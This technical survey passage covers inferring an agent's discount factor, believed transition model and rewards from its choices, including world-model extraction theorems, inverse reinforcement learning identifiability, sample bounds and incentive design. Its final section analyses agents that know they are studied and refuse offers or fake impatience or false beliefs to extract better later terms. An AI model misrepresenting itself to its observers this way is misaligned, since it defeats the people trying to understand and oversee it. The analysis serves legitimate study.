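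A longer delay separates the impatient agent from the doubtful one. Impatience applies at every step, so doubling the delay doubles the impatient agent's minimum bonus to 4.00. Doubt about the payment applies only once, so the doubtful agent's minimum bonus rises only to 3.34. The delay does not separate the doubtful agent from the one who values the immediate payoff more, because their minimum bonuses depend on r and q only through the ratio r/q. An offer of immediate cash would separate them, because the doubtful agent would give up the payoff for 1.00 and the other would require 1.20.

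If the doubt recurs at every step, varying the delay cannot distinguish the doubt from impatience. An agent who thinks the job survives each step with probability p gives a bonus k steps away the weight (pγ)ᵏ, so its choices reveal only the product pγ. The first and fourth agents have the same product, 0.933, so they accept the same bonuses at every delay.

In any Markov decision process, an agent with discount factor γ and believed transition model P behaves the same as a second agent with any larger discount factor γ′ below 1 and a suitably adjusted model. The adjusted model multiplies every probability in P by γ/γ′ and assigns the remaining probability to an end state worth nothing. Since γ′ times the new probabilities equals γ times the old ones, the Bellman equation is the same for both agents. They therefore behave the same way no matter what the designer pays in the other states.

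The two agents still need different incentives. A guarantee that the agent trusts, such as money held by a third party, lowers the smallest bonus the fearful agent will accept for the ten-step job from 2.00 to 1.67, but doesn't change the impatient agent's. Offering the guarantee also tests which kind of agent it is, because the guarantee changes what the agent expects without changing its patience or its present rewards.

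Even a designer who knows the agent's rewards and discount factor can rarely infer its believed transition model from its behaviour under one set of rewards. In the logit model with three states and two actions, the designer observes three log-odds, one for each state. The believed model contains twelve free probabilities, two for each of the six pairs of state and action. Each set of rewards gives at most three equations, so the designer needs at least four sets, and the agent's beliefs must stay the same across all of them.

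If the agent has γ = 0, no number of payments will make its choices reveal its transition model. It considers only its immediate reward, so it behaves the same whether it knows exactly where its actions lead or has no idea.

### Recovering the model from an agent with known goals

A designer can learn much more if it can set the agent's goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned the transition probabilities of its environment, and that an observer can extract them from its choices. Planning derives a policy from a transition model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from the policy and the model. The theorem covers the remaining case, in which the observer knows the policy and the goals and infers the model.

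The environment is a Markov decision process without a reward function or a discount factor. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities do not change over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always sees which state it is in.

A simple goal is to reach one of a chosen set of states, or to take a chosen action there, now, in the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is a list of simple goals that the agent must achieve in order. A composite goal consists of one or more such lists, and the agent succeeds if it completes any of them. The depth of a goal is the length of its longest list. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

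The agent follows a deterministic rule that maps a goal and the history so far to an action. It does not have to be perfect. For every composite goal up to depth n, it only has to satisfy a regret bound:

Pr(the agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × (the highest probability that any policy could attain)

The number δ is the agent's maximum failure rate relative to the best policy. If the best policy would achieve a goal 60 percent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 54 percent of the time.

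Under these assumptions, the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For δ = 0.1 and goals up to depth 101, the error is at most 0.07 if P = 0.5 and 0.03 if P = 0.05. An error of 0.03 is large relative to a probability of 0.05, so even a competent agent may know little about rare transitions. For any fixed δ below 1, the bound approaches zero as the depth of goals the agent can handle increases.

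The proof consists of an algorithm for finding the estimate:

1. Pick a transition to measure, from state s under action a to state s′, and call its probability p. Pick another action b and a number of trials n.
2. Give the agent a composite goal with two options. In the first, it must begin with action a, then visit s and take action a there n times, landing in s′ at most k times. In the second, it must begin with action b and then make the same n trials, landing in s′ more than k times.
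3. Record the agent's first action, which shows which option it has chosen.
4. Raise k until the agent switches from b to a, and call this value k*.
5. Estimate p as (k* − ½)/n.
6. Repeat for the other transitions.

The goals have depth 2n + 1. Since the agent can always get back to s, its success depends only on how the n trials turn out, and the number of times it lands in s′ follows a binomial distribution. An optimal agent therefore switches when k reaches the median of that distribution. If p = 0.3 and n = 10, the agent lands in s′ at most twice with probability 0.38 and at most three times with probability 0.65, so it switches at k = 3 and the estimate is 0.25. With 100 trials it switches at k = 30, which gives 0.295. A less competent agent may switch too early or too late. With δ = 0.4 and ten trials, it could switch at k = 2, because 0.38 is more than 60 percent of 0.62, the probability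 of landing in s′ more than twice. The estimate would then be 0.15.

The observer needs to see only the agent's first action towards a goal, but the agent must be capable of goals that span more than one step. Richens and colleagues consider a "myopic" agent, which is optimal for goals about the next step and has no guaranteed competence beyond it. Unlike the agent with γ = 0, it cares where its next action leads, yet its policy places no limits on any transition probability. If all actions had the same effects, every choice would be optimal whatever those effects were, so any pattern of choices is compatible with any probability between 0 and 1. Even if the agent picked only strictly better actions, its choices would show which action is more likely to reach a goal, but not how likely that action is to reach it.

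### How well the extraction works

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the algorithm, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes (landing in s′) and a run of failures. The observer first determines whether the agent considers a success or a failure more likely. If the agent considers a success more likely, the observer offers it a choice between n successes in a row and k failures in a row, and raises k until the agent prefers the successes. With p = 0.7 and n = 10, the agent switches at k = 3, because the chance of ten successes is 0.028 and the chance of three failures is 0.027. The observer then solves p¹⁰ = (1 − p)^2.5 and estimates p as 0.72.

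The environment had 20 states and 5 actions, with random transition probabilities and at most five possible outcomes for each pair of state and action. The agents learned their own models of it from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, and then planned with these models. The algorithm had access only to the agents' choices. The table gives its mean error over ten agents for each amount of training:

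| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 5,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.082 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.046 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

Increasing the goal depth beyond about 100 hardly reduces the error. The remaining error probably comes from the agents rather than the algorithm. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each of the 100 state-action pairs about 100 times, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 trials gives an average error of about 0.03.

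All the agents failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied the regret bound for any δ below 1. The mean error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, so the method seems to tolerate uneven competence. But these agents planned with an explicit model, which makes them an easy case. The experiment does not show how well the method works on agents that learn without one.

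Richens and colleagues show that, with a small change in the assumptions, the algorithm can also recover the transition model the agent believes, with the same bound on the error. The observer assumes that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model, rather than in the real environment. The same choices can thus be evidence about P_true or P_agent, depending on which assumption the observer makes.

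Either way, the observer must be able to set the agent's goals, and the agent must be competent at pursuing them. An operator can give such goals to a robot built to follow instructions, but an employer can't make a worker want at most three out of ten sales calls to succeed. The employer could try offering a large payment for that outcome, but a worker who discounts the future would also consider how long each option takes. Suppose it takes longer to return to s from s′ than from elsewhere. An impatient agent would then tend to avoid the option with more landings in s′, even if that option were more likely to achieve the goal, and the observer would mistake its impatience for a low estimate of p. The algorithm avoids this problem because its agents care only about achieving the goal, however long it takes.

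An older theorem in decision theory separates beliefs from desires. Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if maximising expected utility, with one particular utility function and one particular set of beliefs. Richens and colleagues point out that his theorem requires the agent's ranking of all its possible actions, while a policy shows only the agent's top choice.

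### Agents that randomise or cannot see the state

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes the assumptions that the agent never randomises and that it always sees the state. With an agent that randomises, the observer looks for the value of k at which action a becomes more probable than b as its first move. For goals of depth 2n + 1, the error is at most

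√[2p(1 − p)L/n] + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = ln[2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)]

At depth 101, with p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this comes to 0.12, compared with 0.07 for a deterministic agent. The failure rate δ must now be below one half, because an agent that chose between the two options by coin toss would attain at least half of the best possible success rate on every one of these goals, and its choices would reveal nothing about the transition model.

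The same bound holds if the agent receives only imperfect signals of its state, even if all the states look alike. Because the goals have no deadline, an agent that wanders at random will eventually have taken action a in state s n times, so it never needs to know where it is. It needs to know p only to choose its first action.

Cifuentes is cautious about this result because the goals refer to the true states, so an agent could achieve one without noticing. If the goals referred to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent might not need to know the transition probabilities. The result might also fail if the agent had a reason to hurry, since moving at random would no longer be optimal. The result therefore offers little assurance about agents that discount.

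Cifuentes also proves that goals with only two lists are enough for deterministic agents with δ below one half. The lists are runs of successes and runs of failures, like those in the experiment. The error then shrinks about as fast as (log n)/n, compared with 1/√n for the general bound of Richens and colleagues. The number of goals the observer needs for each transition grows only in proportion to n.

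### Predicting behaviour in a new environment

Knowing how an agent expects its actions to work in familiar circumstances may not be enough to predict what it will do in unfamiliar ones. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much such knowledge reveals about an agent that makes a single decision. Since nothing is deferred, the discount factor plays no part. They make three main assumptions:

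- The agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world and chose the decision with the highest expected utility in that model.
- The observer has data on what follows from every decision in the familiar environment, including the utility that the agent gets.
- The agent is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the familiar environment are correct.

In the example, an AI system chooses between two treatments for a disease. Patients fall into five equally common types, which the observer cannot tell apart. Blood pressure is either 0 or 1, and 1 is the good outcome.

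| Type of patient | Blood pressure | Outcome of treatment 0 | Outcome of treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Treatment 1 works for 60 percent of patients and treatment 0 for 40 percent, so the system chooses treatment 1. Suppose a hospital wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to 1. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4. But the data don't show how the other three types would respond to either treatment with a blood pressure of 1, so a grounded agent could believe anything about them. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that both fit the data perfectly. In the first, treatment 1 works for 80 percent of patients in the new environment and treatment 0 for 20 percent. In the second, treatment 1 works for 40 percent and treatment 0 for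 80 percent. The observer cannot tell which model the system has learned, so they cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

Without data, the agent could believe that treatment 1's advantage over treatment 0 is anywhere between −1 and 1. The data narrow this range. Among the 40 percent of patients whose blood pressure was already 1, treatment 1 works for all and treatment 0 for half, which contributes 0.2 to the advantage. The remaining 60 percent could add or subtract up to 0.6, so the agent must believe the advantage is between −0.4 and 0.8.

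The general rule follows the same logic. Let z be the condition that the new environment imposes on everyone. If the agent has no further information about the case, the observer can rule out a decision d* exactly when, for some other decision d,

E_d[Y | z] P_d(z) > E_d*[Y | z] P_d*(z) + 1 − P_d*(z)

E_d[Y | z] is the average utility after decision d in the cases where z already held, and P_d(z) is the share of those cases. For all the other cases, the left side uses the lowest possible utility for d, and the right side uses the highest possible utility for d*. If the decision does not affect how often z holds, z would have to hold in more than half of all cases before the observer could rule out d*, even if d always succeeded in the known cases and d* always failed.

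The limits widen as the assumptions weaken. If the system's beliefs about the familiar environment may be wrong by up to 0.1 in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event), the lower limit on the advantage of treatment 1 falls from −0.4 to −0.55. Bellot and colleagues also consider a system that cares about its own notion of health instead of the measured outcome. If the two agree in at least 90 percent of the cases where the measured outcome is good, the lower limit is −0.64. If the observer does not know how the two are related, the limit is −1, and the data are useless for predicting the choice. Observing the system in several environments can narrow the limits. But if the observer knows that something about blood pressure will change but not how, no amount of data from the familiar environment can rule out either treatment.

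A designer who knows what a grounded agent wants can therefore predict from the data how it will respond to a payment for outcomes that already occur, because the payment does not change what causes those outcomes. A subsidy for the second drug would change the patients themselves, so the observer would again have only the wide limits from the example.

### Planning errors and simplicity

These results all assume that the agent pursues its goals competently or acts sensibly on its own beliefs. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how little an observer can infer about what an agent wants without such an assumption. It describes an agent as a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner includes the agent's biases, false beliefs and any flaws in its reasoning. A planner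 and reward function are compatible with the agent's behaviour if the planner turns that reward function into the observed policy.

Every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because there is always a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward. This remains true if the observer knows the agent's policy and environment perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann single out three pairs that fit any deterministic policy:

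- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces the same behaviour for any reward function.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for whatever it does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent gets a reward of −1 for whatever it does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

For a designer who has observed the agent only without incentives, these three pairs give different predictions about how it would respond to payment. Under the first, paying for another action would have no effect. Under the second, an immediate payment above 1 would change the agent's behaviour, but a deferred one would not. Under the third, paying for an action would drive the agent away from it. Offering a payment would distinguish these three pairs, though other pairs would remain possible. If the designer knew how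 the agent would respond to every possible payment, all the compatible pairs would predict the same behaviour and differ only in what they imply the agent wants.

That remaining disagreement matters to a designer who cares about the agent's welfare. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that no policy is safe for a helper who does not know the reward function. Whatever policy the helper follows, there is some reward function for which the policy's regret (its shortfall from the best possible result) is at least half the worst regret that any policy could produce.

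Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not reliably identify the true pair. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function turns any compatible pair into the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three pairs on the list is easy to construct from the policy, so it is about as simple as a compatible pair can be. They argue that a realistic account of a person's desires and biases is more complex. Reversing both the reward function and the planner also takes very little extra code, so an account in which the person wants the exact opposite, but plans so badly that their behaviour is the same, is about as simple as the true one.

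The length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that the true pair could be the shortest in a contrived language. Their result applies to "reasonable" languages, and how to define "reasonable" is an open problem.

Some critics object that the same argument would suggest that simplicity cannot find the true laws of physics. Physicists divide the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, much as an observer divides a policy into a planner and a reward function. One answer is to accept that simplicity is insufficient in physics too. Another is that the cases may differ, because people may have no reward function in their heads for an observer to discover. The simplest account of a person's behaviour might then predict it very well without mentioning planners or rewards.

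Armstrong and Mindermann argue that observers need "normative assumptions" about the planner or the rewards, which they cannot infer from behaviour alone. In practice, researchers usually restrict the planner to a small family. In 2015, for example, Owain Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with specific biases such as hyperbolic discounting. A designer who assumes that the agent plans consistently with some believed transition model and discount factor is also choosing a family of planners.

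## How much observation is needed

The theorems on γ and P mostly assume unlimited records, which no designer has. If the agent's choices are noisy, the designer can better estimate how often it takes each action by watching it for longer in the same environment. But longer observation cannot distinguish between combinations of reward, transition model and discount factor that predict the same choice frequencies. To distinguish them, the designer has to observe the agent under different conditions, such as new transition probabilities or a new payment.

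### Telling two discount factors apart

In the job example, suppose the designer knows that the immediate payoff is 1, offers a bonus of 2, and wants to know whether γ is 0.95 or 0.90. The agent makes logit choices with noise of unit scale, so its log-odds of taking the job are 2γ¹⁰ − 1. It takes the job 54.9 percent of the time if γ = 0.95 and 42.5 percent if γ = 0.90.

The designer watches n separate choices and sets a cutoff between these two frequencies. For a 5 percent risk of error either way, each frequency must lie 1.645 standard errors from the cutoff. If p₁ and p₂ are the two frequencies, this requires

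n = [1.645 (√(p₁(1 − p₁)) + √(p₂(1 − p₂))) / (p₁ − p₂)]²

About 170 choices are needed. Telling 0.95 from 0.94 takes about 3,000, because the frequencies are only three percentage points apart and the number required grows with the inverse square of the gap.

Choosing the right bonus can greatly reduce the number of observations needed. With a bonus of 4, the agent with a discount factor of 0.95 accepts 80 percent of the time and the agent with 0.90 accepts 60 percent of the time, so about 50 choices are enough to tell them apart. With a bonus of 20, both nearly always accept, and the designer needs about 1,200 choices because the less patient agent rarely refuses.

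If the designer does not know the immediate payoff, a low acceptance rate may mean that the agent is impatient or that it likes the payoff. The designer can offer the bonus of 2 in half the choices and nothing in the other half. The bonus raises the log-odds of acceptance by 2γ¹⁰ whatever the payoff is worth, so the designer can still estimate γ by comparing the two halves, but this takes about 800 choices instead of 170.

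### Data from varied environments

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, calculate how much ambiguity remains after unlimited observation of one environment. They assume that the observer knows P and γ. With |S| states and |A| actions, the reward function has |S| × |A| entries, but the choice probabilities supply only |S| × (|A| − 1) independent numbers. The |S| missing numbers are the values of the states, and these can be anything. For any function v, the reward

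R(s, a) = ln p_a(s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) v(s′)

leads to exactly the observed choices. (Setting the reference action's reward to zero, as economists do, fills this gap by assumption.)

The ambiguity is harmless to a designer who knows the transition probabilities P, the discount factor γ and the scale of the noise in monetary units, and who only wants to add payments in the same environment, because all the candidate rewards then predict the same response. They predict different behaviour if P or γ changes.

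A second environment can remove the ambiguity. Suppose two agents have the same reward function but different known discount factors, transition probabilities or both. Each agent's choices give the formula above with its own v. Both formulas describe the same R, so setting them equal gives |S| × |A| linear equations for the 2|S| unknown values. Cao and colleagues prove that if the two environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to an added constant, which does not affect behaviour.

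*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a computable test for "differ enough". For each action a, the matrices I − γ₁P_a¹ and I − γ₂P_a² are placed side by side, with superscripts marking the two environments, and the results for all actions are stacked. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, meaning that it contains that many independent equations. If only γ differs, the result depends on whether the actions lead to sufficiently different states. Observing one agent before and after its environment changes works as well as observing two agents, provided that its rewards stay the same and it adapts to the change.

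In simulations, the condition held for all 100 random environments with 18 states and five actions. It also held on a grid of 100 squares, both when the agent's chance of slipping varied and when only its discount factor, γ, varied. But an observer who uses differences in γ must already know both discount factors, so the observer can't use this result to discover them.

Variation in the transition model P can in principle help identify the discount factor γ. If an agent with two actions faces two environments, the observer sees 2|S| log-odds. The rewards have 2|S| − 1 unknowns, excluding the constant, which leaves one equation for a shared γ. This equation may have more than one solution, as with the exclusion restrictions in the theorems on γ.

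Rolland and colleagues prove that when an environment has an exogenous variable, one that changes on its own, such as the weather, some parts of the reward function remain hidden however many environments the observer tries. An agent that enjoys sunshine makes the same choices as one that doesn't if its actions affect neither the weather nor its enjoyment of it. The observer may still be able to predict behaviour. On a grid with wind, observing the agent under four different wind distributions was enough to predict its policy under new ones, although its reward remained ambiguous. In a model of a firm's investment, the matrix used to test whether the reward could be identified had rank 552 instead of the required 799. Assuming that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities, including sales and investment, was enough to identify it exactly.

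Two environments can pass the test and still be too similar to be useful. Cao and colleagues note that small errors in the estimated choice probabilities then become large errors in the reward. Rolland and colleagues give a stricter test that allows for the largest likely error in the estimated transition probabilities. The number of samples needed to keep that error below a given size grows with the inverse square of that size.

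### Choosing the environments

An observer who can choose the environments needs surprisingly few. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, vary only P. They first consider an observer who can set any transition probabilities, and an agent that always acts optimally:

1. Divide the states into pairs and let the agent either stay in its state or switch to the other one in the pair. Its choice shows which state it prefers. Repeat with the winners until one state is left, which is the best. Find the worst state in the same way.
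2. In every other state, let the agent choose between staying there forever and a gamble that leads to the worst state forever with probability α and to the best state forever otherwise.
3. Adjust α for each state by bisection until the agent is nearly indifferent. The value of α then shows where the state lies between the worst and the best.

One environment can test all the states at once, so the number of environments grows only with log(|S|/ε), where ε is the precision. For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, about 21 environments are enough. The method recovers the rewards up to a constant and a positive scale factor.

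Both options in each test give a constant expected reward from the next step onwards, so γ cancels, and the observer doesn't need to know it and learns nothing about it. Another bisection could find γ. The agent would choose between a chance α of spending the next step in the best state and the certainty of spending the step after that there, with the worst state at all other times. The agent's choice switches at α = γ, so about seven more environments would locate γ to within 0.01. All this assumes that the agent knows and believes the transition probabilities in each new environment.

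Few observers have that much control. Amin and Singh also test an observer who can only put up walls in a 10 × 10 maze. The agent gets a reward of 10 in one square, 1 in each of five others and nothing in the rest, and the observer knows that γ = 0.8. In each round, the observer uses an approximate method to pick the maze that would rule out the most candidate rewards in the worst case. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any square's estimated reward averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random. With any single maze, the error was more than 5.

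Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also choose which dynamics to observe the agent in. Their method first cycles through all the available dynamics to estimate the reward reliably, then picks whichever will reduce the remaining uncertainty. They prove a bound on the data needed for the estimated reward to carry over to any dynamics, and the bound's rate does not depend on how many dynamics are available to observe.

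### Payments as experiments

A designer who cannot rebuild the agent's environment may still be able to pay the agent. A promise of later payment changes the agent's future prospects but not its present reward, so the designer creates an exclusion restriction instead of assuming one.

Payments also reveal the scale of the agent's rewards, which Amin and Singh's observer cannot learn by changing the environment. In the job example, let μ be the unknown worth of one dollar to the agent, in units of the noise, and r the unknown worth of the immediate payoff. The designer makes three offers for taking the job:

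| Offer | Log-odds of taking the job |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −r |
| $2 at once | 2μ − r |
| $2 at the end | 2μγ¹⁰ − r |

The immediate payment raises the log-odds by 2μ and the deferred one by 2μγ¹⁰, so the ratio of the deferred effect to the immediate one is γ¹⁰. If the immediate effect is 2.0 and the deferred effect is 1.2, then γ¹⁰ is 0.6 and γ is about 0.95. If the agent may doubt that the deferred payment will arrive, the designer also has to vary the delay to separate that doubt from discounting.

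### The bound for policy teaching

In policy teaching, the designer knows P and γ and uses an incentive to test one guess at R per round. Zhang and Parkes prove that the number of rounds is at most

|S| log_b(R_max/δ), where b = 1/(1 − 1/e) and δ = ε(1 − γ)/2γ

Here R_max is the largest absolute reward the agent could have in any state, and ε is the strictness margin. The bound comes from a way of choosing the guess that discards a large share of the candidates every time:

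1. Each state's reward lies between −R_max and R_max, so the candidates fill a box with |S| dimensions and volume (2R_max)^|S|.
2. The designer guesses the centroid, or centre of mass, of the candidates that remain. If the agent does not adopt the target policy, its response rules out the guess.
3. The surviving candidates form a convex set, so a flat cut can separate them from the guess. Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960 that the side of such a cut containing the centroid has at least 1/e of the volume, or about 37 percent. Each failed round therefore leaves at most 63 percent.
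4. A guess that is only slightly wrong still works. If the true reward differs from it by at most δ in every state, the value of any policy differs by at most δ/(1 − γ), and the gap between two actions' Q values by at most 2γδ/(1 − γ). The incentive gives the target action a lead of ε, so the error is tolerable up to δ = ε(1 − γ)/2γ.
5. A failed guess thus rules out a whole cube with sides of length 2δ. The original box has room for (R_max/δ)^|S| such cubes. Since the volume shrinks by a factor of at least b in each round, |S| log_b(R_max/δ) rounds reduce it to the volume of one cube.

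The last step is the loosest, because a long, thin set of candidates can have less volume than a cube and still contain very different rewards.

For 16 states, R_max = 2, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.7, δ is about 0.0021 and the bound is about 239 rounds. Raising γ to 0.95 increases the bound only to about 312, since γ appears inside the logarithm. The number of states matters more. With 100 states and γ = 0.7, the bound is about 1,490.

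Simulations needed far fewer rounds. Zhang and Parkes simulated a child walking home from school, with the designer looking for the best policy its incentive budget allows instead of a fixed target. They used the same γ and ε, up to 16 states, and an R_max of 4, which is twice the largest possible reward. Their best method took fewer than seven rounds on average, while the fixed-target formula gives about 263 for that R_max. In a simulated advertising network with up to 100 states, they report an average of about ten rounds.

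The bound counts only one cut per round, but the agent's new policy supplies an inequality for every state and every action the agent passed over. The designer can also stop as soon as the incentive works, which may happen long before the designer has located the agent's reward. The simulations also used a different way of guessing, because computing the centroid exactly is too hard for large problems. In the best-performing method, the designer picks a reward and an incentive that both satisfy their constraints by as wide a margin as possible.

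Each round also requires many observations. The designer must wait for the agent to adapt to the new incentive and then see what it does in every state. With 16 states, 239 rounds would require at least 3,824 observed choices, and many more if the agent were noisy. The designer also uses P and γ to calculate every cut, so if either is wrong, a cut may rule out the agent's true reward.

### Bounds for limited records

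Computer scientists have also studied how many samples inverse reinforcement learning needs when the observer does not see the whole policy. Behaviour in one environment rarely singles out one reward function, so many of their theorems concern the "feasible set" of all reward functions that fit the behaviour. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves lower bounds on the samples that any method needs to estimate this set. It measures error by the Hausdorff distance between the estimated and true sets, which is the furthest that any reward in either set lies from the nearest reward in the other. This standard is demanding because one badly placed reward is enough to make the error large.

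In *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023) give methods for inferring rewards from existing records and from data the observer collects as it goes. Both need a number of samples that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and their lower bounds show that little improvement is possible. The learned rewards also carry over to a second environment if it is similar enough to the first.

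The feasible set is harder to estimate in large environments. In ordinary reinforcement learning, assuming a simple linear structure can make the number of samples needed independent of the number of states. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) shows that, even with this structure, estimating the feasible set takes at least as many samples of the agent's choices as there are states. The paper proposes scoring each reward by how badly it fits the agent's behaviour instead of estimating the whole set.

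*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a limited number of recorded demonstrations instead of assuming full knowledge of the agents' policies. If at least two agents act under sufficiently different transition probabilities, its method can learn, with high probability, a reward that produces nearly the right behaviour under any other transition probabilities. One agent is enough if the environment will change only slightly.

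All these bounds count the samples needed to learn R. They do not cover how many samples are needed to learn γ, or to discover that the agent's believed transition model is wrong.

### Incentives chosen to reveal the agent's type

A designer who can list every kind of agent it might face has an easier problem, like the choice between γ = 0.95 and γ = 0.90. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Active Inference through Incentive Design in Markov Decision Processes*, choose payments that help to reveal the agent's type when the designer sees the agent only through unreliable sensors. The designer minimises

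H(type | observations) + cost of the payments

H is the conditional entropy, the average uncertainty that remains after the observations. It is 0 bits if the designer is always certain and 1 bit if two equally likely types remain indistinguishable. The method predicts each type's response to a small change in the payments and adjusts the payments until no small change improves the total.

In one simulation, two types of robot had the same rewards and discount factor (γ = 0.9), but one type's dynamics made it much more likely to slip sideways. At first both headed for the same easy target. A larger payment at a target behind obstacles drew both towards it, but only the steadier robot could reach it reliably. The designer's uncertainty about the robot's type, measured as entropy, fell from 0.945 to 0.390 bits. When the robot was the type that slipped more, the designer's average confidence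 in the correct type rose from 55 to about 85 percent.

The method also helped with a longer list of possible types. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference through Incentive Design in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, used five types that differed in dynamics and reward, on a 10 × 10 grid where the designer could pay in 20 of the squares. The method identified the right type 28.7 percent of the time without payments and 57.1 percent with them, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The remaining errors are partly due to the designer also trying to keep payments low.

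In principle the types could differ only in γ, but none of these simulations tests that case. Wei and colleagues also don't give a bound on how many observations the designer needs. If the agent's true type is missing from the list, the designer will settle on a wrong type.

### Learning R, P and γ together

None of these bounds applies when the reward function, believed transition model and discount factor are all unknown. No such bound is possible without further assumptions if the designer can only attach payments to states and actions.

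Fear of cancellation can pass for impatience in the job example, and a similar confusion is possible where nothing can be cancelled. Suppose an agent moves between two states, X and Y, and can wait or push in each. Waiting leads to either state half the time. Two candidate agents have the same rewards but differ in patience and in what they believe pushing does:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
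| Discount factor | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Believed chance that pushing in X leads to X | 0.8 | 0.8375 |
| Believed chance that pushing in Y leads to X | 0.3 | 0.275 |

Agent 1 thinks that pushing in X, rather than waiting, raises the chance of being in X next by 0.30, and agent 2 thinks it raises it by 0.3375. Multiplying each figure by that agent's discount factor gives 0.27 for both. In Y, they think pushing lowers the chance by 0.20 and 0.225 respectively, and both products are 0.18. In the logit model, the future affects the log-odds only through these products and the difference in value between X and Y. That difference is the same for both agents, because waiting gives the same chance of being in X next from either state. The two agents therefore make the same choices with the same frequencies, whatever the designer pays for being in a state or taking an action, so even unlimited data would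 not distinguish them.

A designer who will only ever use such payments does not need to tell the agents apart, since they respond identically. The difference matters if the designer wants to change the environment itself or promise money for a fixed date. A trusted promise of 2 in ten steps' time, wherever the agent is by then, is worth 0.70 to agent 1 now and 0.21 to agent 2, so offering it as a reward for pushing would tell them apart. Once the designer knows γ, it can divide it out of the products and recover what the agent believes about pushing, provided it already knows what the agent believes about waiting.

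## Agents that know they are being studied

An agent that foresees how the designer will use its behaviour may turn down an offer it likes in order to get a better one later. Suppose the designer in the job example knows that the immediate payoff is worth 1, and offers a bonus of 2 to an agent with γ = 0.95. On this job alone, accepting is worth 2 × 0.95¹⁰ − 1, or 0.20, more to the agent than refusing. If the agent refuses, the designer infers that γ is 0.90 and offers 2.87 for the next job, which starts ten steps later. If the agent accepts, the next offer is 2 again. The extra 0.87 would arrive 20 steps from now, so it is worth 0.31 today, and one later job is enough to outweigh the 0.20 lost by refusing.

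With only one later job, an agent with γ = 0.99 would still accept, because refusing would mean giving up 0.81 now to gain 0.71. With two later jobs at the higher bonus, every agent patient enough to want the first job does better by refusing it. The designer then learns nothing about γ from a refusal. An acceptance is better evidence, because the agent gains from looking impatient and has no reason to look patient.

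The agent can misrepresent its believed transition model in the same way. It could act as if it believed each step carried a 5 percent risk of cancellation, which would justify holding out for 2.79.

Noisy choices do not remove the problem. With unit noise, an honest agent accepts the bonus of 2 about 55 percent of the time. An agent that foresees one later job at the higher bonus accepts about 50 percent of the time, and a designer who ignores this foresight will estimate γ at 0.93. The estimate is wrong because the designer's model of the agent's environment leaves out the designer. To correct the model, the designer would have to know how the agent expects its choices to affect later offers.

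### The ratchet effect

Economists first studied this problem in planned economies, where a factory that beat its target could expect a higher target the next year. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, describes using current performance to set future targets as an almost universal feature of economic planning. The factory has to weigh the reward for a good year against the harder targets that follow. Economists call the tendency to hold back for this reason the ratchet effect.

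Weitzman assumed that the planner follows a fixed rule for revising targets. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, argue that real planners usually cannot commit to such a rule. In their model, a firm is either productive or unproductive, and only the firm knows which. The planner offers a payment scheme, sees how much the firm produces, updates its beliefs and offers a new scheme for a second period. Each side anticipates what the other will do.

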